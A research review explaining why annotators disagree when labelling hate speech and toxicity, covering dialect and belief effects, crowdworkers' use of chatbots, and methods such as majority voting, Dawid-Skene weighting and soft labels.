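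| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

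The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, perhaps because some workers ticked one box and moved on. It needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice. Some workers instead went through all their tweets once for each label. Those who applied a label in the first round used it more often than those who applied it in the second, perhaps because workers were tired by the second round.

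The majority labels for hate speech also varied between layouts, with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for any two layouts. Some of this variation would have appeared even if the layout had stayed the same, because a new group of three people labelled each tweet every time. Chance differences between people much less plausibly explain the differences in the overall percentages, which are based on about 9,000 judgments per layout.

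Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of the layout's effect. If every tweet has one true label, the effect is error, and researchers should look for the layout that causes the least error. If the labels from different layouts are equally valid, researchers who change the layout also slightly change the concept they are measuring. Either way, researchers need to report the layout so that others can repeat the work.

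### Context that annotators do not see

Better questions do not help much if annotators cannot tell what a post means. They often see it without knowing who wrote it or what it was replying to. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, point out that people fill such gaps differently. An annotator who imagines that a rude comment is a reply to something worse may excuse it, while another may take it as an unprovoked insult. Annotators also disagree about quotations. Some label any post that repeats a slur as toxic, and others make an exception if the writer is criticising the person who used it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which annotators judged most comments differently when they could see the context.

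Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, tried to count how often different causes lead to disagreement. They started with tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter that five crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not. A linguist then read 2,574 tweets on which at least one worker had disagreed and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disputed tweets | Examples |
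|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66% | Divisive topics, swearing, threats |
| Ambiguity | 20% | Sarcasm, rhetorical questions, reported speech |
| Missing information | 14% | Unclear "this" or "them", one tweet from a longer thread, unfamiliar slang |
| Carelessness | 0.5% | An obviously harmless tweet labelled offensive |

One of the ambiguous tweets was a news headline about armed white bystanders taunting protesters. It had no quotation marks around the whole text, so a reader could mistake the taunt for the poster's own opinion. Another tweet was missing information. It announced "a farce in three parts" and ended with a colon, and the parts were presumably in later tweets that the workers never saw.

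These shares are rough. The linguist inferred the causes from the tweets and did not ask the workers to explain their labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticises this approach for inferring personal bias from features of the text, such as a divisive topic, when bias depends on who the annotator is. A second linguist labelled 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists agreed with a kappa of 0.59. About 40% of tweets had more than one cause, and missing information often appeared alongside subjectivity, so the 14% probably understates how often context was a problem. The figure for carelessness is very low because the original workers faced strict quality checks, and carelessness may be much more common in less closely supervised datasets.

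### One text, several readings

*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* specified three ways to read the same text. Its five researchers drew 100 items at random from each of three datasets: HateXplain, a collection of news-site comments known as Jigsaw, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which includes many offensive jokes. They labelled the items as offensive, normal or undecided under each reading. Under the strict reading, a text was offensive if it contained any offensive word and normal if it didn't. Under the relaxed reading, they could consider what the text implied and in what circumstances it might be acceptable. Under the third, they imagined that the author belonged to the group the text was about.

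| Share of items with the same label | HateXplain | Jigsaw | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and relaxed | 87% | 95% | 59% |
| Relaxed and author from the group | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Strict and original label | 77% | 91% | 54% |
| Relaxed and original label | 80% | 92% | 86% |

In the Social Bias Inference Corpus sample, 41 of the 100 items changed label between the strict and relaxed readings. Under the strict reading, cruel jokes with no rude words are labelled normal, and harmless swearing is labelled offensive. If a dataset's instructions do not say which reading to use, two careful annotators could disagree about two items in five. Few labels changed in the Jigsaw sample, but more than 90 of its items were normal under every reading.

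Imagining a different author made surprisingly little difference. The speaker's identity may still matter, because the researchers only pictured someone from the group and had no information about the real author or audience. Some texts remained hard to classify, such as the phrase "why Arabs lose wars" from HateXplain, which could be a taunt or the title of a lecture on military history.

Specifying the reading did not generally make the researchers agree more. They were unanimous on 61% of the HateXplain items under the strict reading and 58% under the relaxed one, compared with 62% for the original annotators. The comparison slightly disadvantages the researchers, because there were five of them and only three original annotators per item. Still, the relaxed instruction asked annotators to think of possible situations, and different people will think of different ones.

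### Disagreements that turn out to be compatible

Showing annotators the conversation should remove some of this guesswork. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) did this for Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators per comment read the original post and the chain of replies, then judged whether the comment might come across as toxic or otherwise negative towards someone. Fleiss' kappa for this question still averaged only 0.42 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 between languages. Nobody labelled the same comments without the thread, so the effect of the context is unknown.

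Annotators who found any toxic implications in a comment also answered detailed questions about the main one, such as whom it concerned and whether it was about the past, present or future. Schouten and colleagues examined disagreements over these details in 47 English comments. The annotators reviewed their own and one another's answers, corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining differences. They called answers compatible if both were correct, and different readings if the answers conflicted but each rested on a reasonable understanding of the comment.

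| Question | Same answer at first | Error | Compatible answers | Different readings | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the implication concerns | 68% | 6% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| What kind of claim it makes | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Past, present or future | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| The implication as a whole | 4% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 22% |

Mixed cases are included under the rightmost cause that applied, and rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100%.

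Annotators can give different answers that are still compatible, as they did for a comment about the earthquake in Turkey. The comment mentioned people who saw the disaster as God's punishment, and also accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks as the main implication, while the other two recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The comment contained both ideas, and the annotators had picked different ones. The annotators could not reconcile their answers about another comment, which equated the far-right Proud Boys with Antifa and proposed locking them in one cell to fight. One annotator thought it wished harm on Antifa in particular, another thought it wished harm on both, and the third recorded only that both would behave badly.

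After the annotators corrected their errors, their answers to each detailed question matched or were compatible for at least 72% of comments. For the implication as a whole, the figure was only about 43%, because a difference on any one detail broke the match. The annotators were also judging their own work, and may have been generous in accepting a colleague's answer as reasonable.

The results do not carry over directly to the yes-or-no labels in most datasets, because Schouten and colleagues analysed only comments that all three annotators had already agreed were toxic by implication. This excluded disputes over whether a comment was toxic at all, though some of those disputes may have the same cause. If one annotator notices the criticism of a politician and another notices a slight against a religious group, they could easily label the same comment differently, and a dataset that stores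 only "toxic" or "not toxic" would not show why.

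## Disagreement that comes from the people who label

Annotators may choose different labels even when the question is clear and they can see the whole conversation. Some read the post carefully and judge it differently, while others click an answer without reading it. The labels alone do not show which happened.

### Dialect and assumptions about the writer

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied how crowdworkers label tweets in African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans. They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect, then compared these estimates with the labels in two crowdsourced datasets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson and colleagues' data and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta and colleagues' data (0 means no relationship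 and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with "hate speech" in the Davidson data was slightly negative, so workers mostly gave tweets in the dialect the milder of the two harmful labels.

The team trained a classifier on the Davidson data, and it wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Crowdworkers had labelled all of these tweets inoffensive, so the model linked the dialect with offence even more strongly than the workers had.

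The correlations do not prove that workers misjudged the tweets, because they could also arise if the tweets in one dialect were more offensive on average. The team assumed that they were not. An experiment on Mechanical Turk gives more direct evidence. Three groups of workers labelled the same 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third had instructions to consider the writer's likely race. The table shows how often workers in each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

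| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were worded the same throughout, so some workers must have changed their answers because of what they believed about the writer. For "offends me", only the effect of race was statistically significant. The lower figures are not clearly the right ones. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

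### Beliefs about race and free speech

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five merely contained swearing. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as resentment of minorities or denial that racial inequality exists.

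Workers with stronger racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in workers' average ratings. Workers also rated the posts as less racist if they were more conservative (−0.44) or believed more strongly that offensive speech should be free (−0.47), and as more racist if they believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (0.53).

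Gender and race mattered less. Women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap between Black and white workers was similar in size, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered these posts.

For the posts in African American English, workers' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with their ratings of how racist the posts were, and so accounted for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. Black and white workers found these posts about equally offensive. Workers with more traditional values were more offended by swearing (a correlation of 0.25).

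The team repeated the exercise with 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 people, so that each post had six ratings, as it might in an ordinary crowdsourced dataset. Workers with stronger racist beliefs again gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, especially posts containing a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

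Much of this disagreement must have come from people who read the posts and judged them differently. Careless clicking is a poor explanation for these results, because people who answer at random give ratings unrelated to their beliefs, which weakens the correlation between the two.

### A survey of 17,280 people

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, an anonymous message board. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same point for only 15% of comments.

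That figure makes disagreement look worse than it usually is. On a five-point scale, one "slightly toxic" among four "not at all toxic" ratings counts as disagreement. The team also favoured contested comments when choosing the sample. In a pilot, people disagreed most about comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, so the team drew half of the final sample from that range. Wide splits were much less common. About 7.5% of comments had ratings as widely spread as two "not at all toxic", one "slightly", one "very" and one "extremely".

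Kumar and colleagues then tested which traits were associated with rating a random comment at least "moderately toxic". The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. If other participants rated a comment toxic 25% of the time, LGBTQ+ participants would do so about 35% of the time. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. For people who had seen others targeted, the odds were only 0.78 times as high, perhaps because they had grown used to such content.

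Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives. *Annotators with Attitudes* did find a clear effect of politics, with conservatives giving lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to swearing. Such differences could cancel out in a broad mix of comments, which may be why the two results seem to conflict.

### How the mix of people changes what gets removed

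The same survey asked whether each comment should be allowed or removed, or whether that depended on the context. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used these answers to study how moderation outcomes depend on who decides. Its data cover 16,221 of the respondents and 102,463 comments, with about five answers per comment.

The first analysis compared how different people judged the same comment, adjusting for age, education and politics. Only comments on which people disagreed about removal can contribute to this comparison, so the rates are much higher than the 15% across all answers. Women wanted a comment removed 33% of the time and men 30%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents wanted removal 33% of the time and others 31%.

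Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents all wanted more content removed than white respondents did. Chen and Lee give rates of 39%, 35% and 33% respectively, but their regression table shows a larger effect for Black respondents than for Asian respondents, so they may have swapped the rates for those two groups.

Women rated the same comments as very slightly less toxic than men did but were more likely to want them removed, so finding a comment toxic and wanting it removed are different judgements.

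Chen and Lee then simulated teams of moderators:

1. They choose a mix, such as 90% men, and weight the respondents so that their other traits still match the US population.
2. They draw 20 respondents to serve as moderators and gather every comment that at least one of them had rated.
3. For each comment, they pick one moderator at random from those who had rated it. If that person had answered "should be removed", the comment disappears. "It depends on the context" counts as keeping it.
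4. They average each group's toxicity ratings over all the comments, and then over those that remain. The percentage fall is the group's toxicity reduction.
5. They repeat this 2,000 times with new teams and average the results.

Suppose women rate four comments 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. If the moderators remove the comment rated 3, the average falls to 1, a reduction of 33%.

The toxicity that women perceived fell by 22.5% when 10% of the moderators were male, but by only 12% when 90% were male. Sexual orientation had a similar effect. When almost all the moderators were non-LGB, perceived toxicity fell by about 10% for LGB users and 18% for others, and the reductions were equal only when about 40% of moderators were LGB.

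Chen and Lee also tried realistic mixes of moderators. When the moderators matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. When they matched Reddit's volunteers in age, education and mostly male gender balance, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four realistic mixes, between 10.6% and 13.5%, even when the moderators matched the population. LGB users also had smaller reductions, 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for others. One reason may be that Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic on a scale from 0 to 4, so other moderators would leave up some comments that these groups found toxic.

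The method probably exaggerates how much people gain from having moderators from their own group. Each comment has only about five ratings, including one from the moderator who decides on it. When a Black moderator removes a comment, their rating is often the only one from a Black respondent, so the removal tends to reduce the toxicity measured for Black users. Some of this effect would appear even if individuals differed but groups did not. It cannot explain all the results, because Hispanic respondents are also a small group in the data, yet their reduction with representative moderators was 26.6%.

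Chen and Lee repeated the simulation with several moderators voting on each comment, and used a model to estimate the answers people had not given. When removal required three votes out of five, Black users still had a smaller reduction than white users until about 60% of moderators were Black. For LGB users, the threshold was about 70% LGB moderators. However, Chen and Lee adjusted the estimated answers to match each group's original pattern of ratings and removals, so the same exaggeration may affect these results.

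The simulation uses respondents' personal opinions, whereas professional moderators apply a platform's policy. Detailed guidelines greatly reduced disagreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and they might also reduce the effect of who the moderators are. Chen and Lee do not present their percentages as estimates for any real platform. Their simulation supports the narrower conclusion that when people judge by their own standards, changing the mix of people can change which comments are kept and who benefits.

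### Groups and individuals

These group differences are little help in predicting what one person will do. If 100 women and 100 men judged the same contested comment, about 33 of the women and 30 of the men would want it removed. The best guess for any one person, woman or man, is that they would keep it. Assuming that an individual behaves like the average of their group is known in social science as the ecological fallacy.

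In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this with part of Kumar and colleagues' data, about 112,000 ratings by 5,002 people. Their basic model learned each person's habits from their earlier ratings. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a control version, they assigned people to groups at random.

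| Annotators | Individual ratings only | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The figures are F1 scores out of 100 for predicting individual ratings. Real groups did not significantly improve the scores for gender or any other trait. But the basic model already had examples of each person's ratings, so this experiment cannot show how much demographic traits would help predict a new annotator's ratings.

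Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets containing 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people of qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, adding their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but adding an identification number for each person helped much more. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, the demographic details gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain came mainly from people with an unusual combination of traits, which had identified them to the model much as an identification number would.

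Annotators' opinions may be more useful than their demographic traits for predicting how they rate toxicity. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) inferred people's demographic traits from their survey answers and found that the inferred traits predicted toxicity ratings about as well as the real ones. The real traits may therefore add little information to the survey answers.

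*Who and What?* (2026) found that only two annotator characteristics mattered in every split of its data: whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These results are close to circular, since someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, linked hate speech judgments to age and personality, but their 170 annotators judged only one hateful post and one neutral one.

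Group differences can be real even if they predict individuals poorly. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently explained part of the polarisation in toxicity and hate speech labels. A researcher can infer little about one annotator from a difference of a few percentage points, but that difference can affect many labels in a dataset if most of the annotators come from one group.

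The direction of the difference is also hard to predict. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside each group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Adding annotators from the group being discussed may therefore produce fewer "toxic" labels.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects to comparing insiders with outsiders at all, because doing so assumes that everyone in a community reacts to slurs the same way. Dutta and colleagues' toxicity ratings support this objection, since LGBTQ annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than with the control group. One Black annotator on a panel of three adds one person's judgment, which may be valuable but cannot represent Black readers in general.

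### Careless work

Some annotators do not do the task. Those who click at random reduce agreement, so a researcher may notice them, but those who always click the most common answer are much harder to detect. In Chen and Lee's data, 85% of the answers did not call for removal, so a worker who never chose removal would match most of the other answers without reading anything.

30% of Kumar and colleagues' participants never recommended removing a comment. About a tenth of them rated at least one comment "extremely toxic", so they probably noticed the toxicity but opposed removal. The rest might have held the same view, seen only mild comments, or hurried through, and their removal answers would be the same in each case.

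Researchers try to catch careless workers with attention checks, which are questions that any attentive person should get right. Kumar and colleagues asked participants at the end which term the survey had used throughout ("toxic"), and also had them define it. These checks can show that someone read part of the survey, but not that they read all 20 comments. Participants also had a reason to hurry, because they earned $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour.

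Hidden test posts with known answers check the labelling more directly, but the answers must be obvious. If researchers use a borderline post, they will reject careful people who disagree with them. Rejecting workers for low agreement has the same drawback. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, excluded a crowdworker on those grounds who had passed the attention checks.

### Workers who use language models

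Checks of this kind rely on inattentive workers getting them wrong, but a chatbot can answer most of them correctly. The best-known estimate of how many workers use chatbots, 33% to 46%, comes from a single task in 2023, in which Mechanical Turk workers summarised texts. It does not show how many workers used chatbots to label posts, and Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk.

More recent figures for suspected AI use vary greatly between marketplaces. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in mid-2025. They recorded when participants copied questions or pasted in text from elsewhere, and asked them whether they had used AI. On this evidence, they suspected 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific of using AI. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so requiring a high rating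 did little to screen out suspected AI use.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and some of the Mechanical Turk participants who said they had may have been clicking at random. The survey had only about 50 people on each marketplace, and 41% of those on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, which could mean some were working together.

Of the suspected chatbot users, 67% correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots can easily answer the question, but Xu and Malkin think that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, simple questions can still identify some of them. Speed is a less reliable sign, because the suspected users took longer on average than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

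In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers written by language models. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Of these 44 researchers, 57% excluded the answers and 14% kept them without any special treatment.

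The 44% is the share of survey respondents who reported the problem, not an estimate of how many workers use chatbots. Researchers who had run into the problem were probably more likely to answer the survey, and others may have had it without noticing. Among respondents with over five years of crowdsourcing experience, the share was higher, at 60%, which fits with some cases going unnoticed.

All these figures come from tasks in which people write text, so researchers can look for pasted text or a distinctive style. A worker who labels posts can show one to a chatbot, read its answer and click "hateful" without leaving either trace. How common this is in hate speech labelling remains unknown.

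### Why machine-written labels can raise agreement

If 60% of careful readers would call a post hateful and 40% would not, two independent readers would choose the same label 52% of the time. If both instead use the answer of a chatbot that always labels the post the same way, they will agree every time. Over many posts, this raises kappa and alpha because the workers are repeating one judgment.

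If the project was meant to record people's own views, a chatbot's labels are invalid even when they look sensible, because the views of the 40% are missing. If workers were meant to apply a written rule, a chatbot's label may be correct, and may well be better than a random click. But workers who use the chatbot will share any mistakes it makes, such as marking every slur as hate speech, and a majority vote cannot correct them.

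*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among six language models with agreement among 34 Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups used the same definitions to label posts about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy, satire and two other categories. Average alpha was 0.70 for the best combinations of models and 0.62 for the best sets of human labels. The models' higher agreement does not make their labels more accurate. Some of the human labels may also have come from machines, since the workers did the task in September 2025, shortly after Xu and Malkin's survey. However, Wang and colleagues accepted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status.

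Agreement may also fall if only some workers use a chatbot, or if they use different ones. A team that keeps the workers who agree most with one another could make the problem worse, because three people who consult the same chatbot will seem to be its most reliable annotators, and the team may exclude a careful reader who disagrees with them.

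## Turning several labels into one

When researchers have several labels for a post but need one, most store the majority label. This works well if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Suppose three annotators each have an 80% chance of labelling a post correctly. All three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority will be right 89.6% of the time.

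When most people misread a post, adding votes makes the majority label less likely to be correct. This would happen, for example, if each annotator had only a 30% chance of noticing that a post quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

| Chance that one annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

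Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while concentrating the errors in posts that people tend to misread. If annotators have an 80% chance of labelling nine posts in ten correctly, but only a 30% chance on the tenth, which is easily misread, replacing one annotator with a majority of five independent annotators raises overall accuracy from 75% to 86%. The easily misread posts then account for 62% of the wrong labels, up from 28%.

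The middle row of the table also applies to posts with no correct answer. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, the majority label from three randomly chosen people will still be "not hateful" about 35% of the time.

Close votes are common in some datasets. For *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), five crowdworkers labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. They were unanimous on about 43% of the tweets and split three to two on 28%, although the team had deliberately picked many tweets that were hard to classify automatically. Sandri and colleagues later examined the same tweets for causes of disagreement.

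Leonardelli and colleagues then trained models on the majority labels, using 900 tweets at a time. The average F1 score was 0.75 for a model trained on unanimous tweets and 0.64 for one trained on three-to-two splits. Training on 2,700 tweets from all levels of agreement also gave 0.75, so adding contested tweets did not raise the score. This is a good reason to leave close votes out of the training data if the aim is to predict majority labels. They nevertheless want more contested tweets in datasets, especially for testing, because models will have to classify such tweets in use.

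### Weighting annotators by their error rates

A majority vote gives every worker the same weight. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), it can work quite well when most workers are accurate and about equally so. If some are much more accurate than others, researchers can give the better workers' votes more weight, but they first need to know who those workers are.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate this without knowing the right answers. They were dealing with patient records, in which several doctors may record the same patient's history differently. Applied to hate speech, their method has four steps:

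1. Guess the label of each post, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses. Estimate how often the annotator misses hateful posts and how often they call harmless posts hateful. Also estimate how common hateful posts are.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each post is hateful. Votes from annotators with low error rates now count for more.
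4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give an example of step 3 in which the method overturns a majority. If the example's two unnamed labels are taken to be "hateful" and "not hateful", two annotators choose "hateful" and a third, more accurate one chooses "not hateful".

| | If the post is hateful | If it is not hateful |
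|---|---|---|
| Share of posts of this kind | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the first annotator says "hateful" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the second says "hateful" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the third says "not hateful" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the post is hateful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though the annotators voted two to one that it was. The probability is low partly because hateful posts are rare in this example. But even if they made up half of all posts, it would be only 34%, because the first two annotators often call harmless posts hateful.

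The method also handles some kinds of careless work. If an annotator says "hateful" 90% of the time whatever the post contains, their vote has no effect on the result, because it is as likely for a hateful post as for a harmless one. A strict annotator who rarely misses hate but often flags harmless posts can still be useful, since a "not hateful" from that person is strong evidence that the post is harmless.

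Weighted votes can come closer to expert judgment. In *Help! Need Advice on Identifying Advice* (2020), crowdworkers marked sentences that contained advice, and labels weighted by the Dawid–Skene method agreed with experts' labels more than majority votes did. Most readers could probably settle their differences over what counts as advice by discussion, but this is less true of hate speech.

### When a minority view looks like poor work

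The Dawid–Skene method rates annotators by how well they agree with their peers, because it has no outside standard of accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls this "a popularity contest for labels". An annotator with a consistent minority view will therefore seem to make many mistakes.

Suppose ten people label the same 100 posts. They agree that 20 are hateful and 60 are not. The other 20 posts contain a slur that members of the targeted group also use among themselves. Ana and seven others label all of these hateful, but Dana and Eli label none of them that way.

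After step 1, 40 posts are labelled "hateful". In step 2, Dana and Eli seem to have missed half of them, so their "not hateful" votes carry little weight in step 3, and further rounds do not change this. The calculation uses only the labels, so it makes no difference that all 20 supposed mistakes concern the same slur.

Ana, Dana and Eli label a new post containing the slur. Ana labels it "hateful" and the other two label it "not hateful", so a majority vote would give "not hateful". Under Dawid–Skene, if Ana's estimated error rate is 5% for both kinds of post, the product for "hateful" is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.095. For "not hateful" it is 0.60 × 0.05 × 1 × 1, or 0.03. Dividing 0.095 by the sum of the two products gives a 76% chance that the post is hateful, so Dawid–Skene labels it "hateful".

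This result is right if the annotators were applying a written rule that bans the slur in every context, because Dana and Eli misapplied the rule. But if the researchers wanted people's own views, the method has discarded those of two careful annotators.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this problem with 150 annotators, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the researchers increased the share of items on which the two groups disagreed, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view but remained accurate for the majority.

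NUTMEG, the team's own method, estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators. It recovered both groups' views well, but it needs many labels per item when one group is small. In simulations where annotators ignored their group's view 10% of the time on average, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy if the minority made up 30% of annotators. If the minority made up 10%, even 15 labels per item did not reach that accuracy.

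The simulation suits NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group shares one view unless they are careless. Real groups seem less uniform, since demographics only weakly predicted annotators' labels in studies by Orlikowski and colleagues. When Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education, it improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

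Some teams remove low-scoring annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a dataset of harmful language in which 123 people had each labelled the same 350 items. Quality checks had already identified 19 of these people as careless. The researchers ranked all the annotators by three common measures, including average kappa with the others, and removed those with the lowest scores.

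Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators worked best. Whichever measure was used to score them, removing more than about 5% moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators, often because it excluded people who disagreed. Most careless annotators had scores like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that statistical methods of this kind mistake differing views for error. Even where that criticism is fair, researchers need a way to deal with annotators who click at random.

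### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If two of three people call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 for "hate speech", 0.33 for "offensive" and 0 for "normal". A model trained on soft labels learns to predict similar probabilities, so it is less likely to give one answer a high probability when a post is contested.

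Soft labels are imprecise when few people label each post. With three annotators and two possible labels, the share who say "hateful" can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, the share in a sample of three will typically be off by about 28 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points would take almost 100 annotators. A model trained on many similar posts can average out some of this error. Soft labels also give careless votes full weight, which is why Ivey and colleagues filter out noise before training.

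### Models of individual annotators

Another approach is to predict how each annotator would label a text and then combine the predictions. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) compared three ways of doing this: a separate model for each annotator, a single model that predicts all the annotators' labels at once, and a "multi-task" model with a shared core and a separate output layer for each annotator.

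The argument for models with a separate output for each annotator is that annotators' disagreements are often systematic and reflect their values, and a majority vote discards this pattern before training begins. Separate outputs can capture that one person objects to profanity and another does not. Differences between the outputs for a new post also indicate that people are likely to disagree about it.

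The multi-task model matched or outperformed one trained on majority labels. Its uncertainty also tracked disagreement among annotators, which could help a moderation team choose posts for human review.

Giving each annotator a separate model output takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of them, and many crowdworkers label too few posts for a model to learn their habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This gave better results than both majority labels and models of individual annotators, and required less training. The groups are based on people's labels, so the method does not assume that people of the same age or gender think alike.

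The Learning with Disagreements competitions have tested such methods on shared datasets. The 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, which instead covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. Fifteen teams submitted predictions of the soft labels, the individual annotators' labels, or both.

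The irony data is the closest to a typical hate speech dataset, with 506 crowdworkers, a yes-or-no question and about five labels per item. The winning team's soft labels were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 points for giving every item the most frequent answer in the training data. In predicting individual annotators' labels, the winner's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

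Predictions were much better for the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled everything and explained their answers. On logical inference, the best error rate for predicting individual annotators' labels was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the simple guess. With so few annotators, a model has far more examples of how each person labels.

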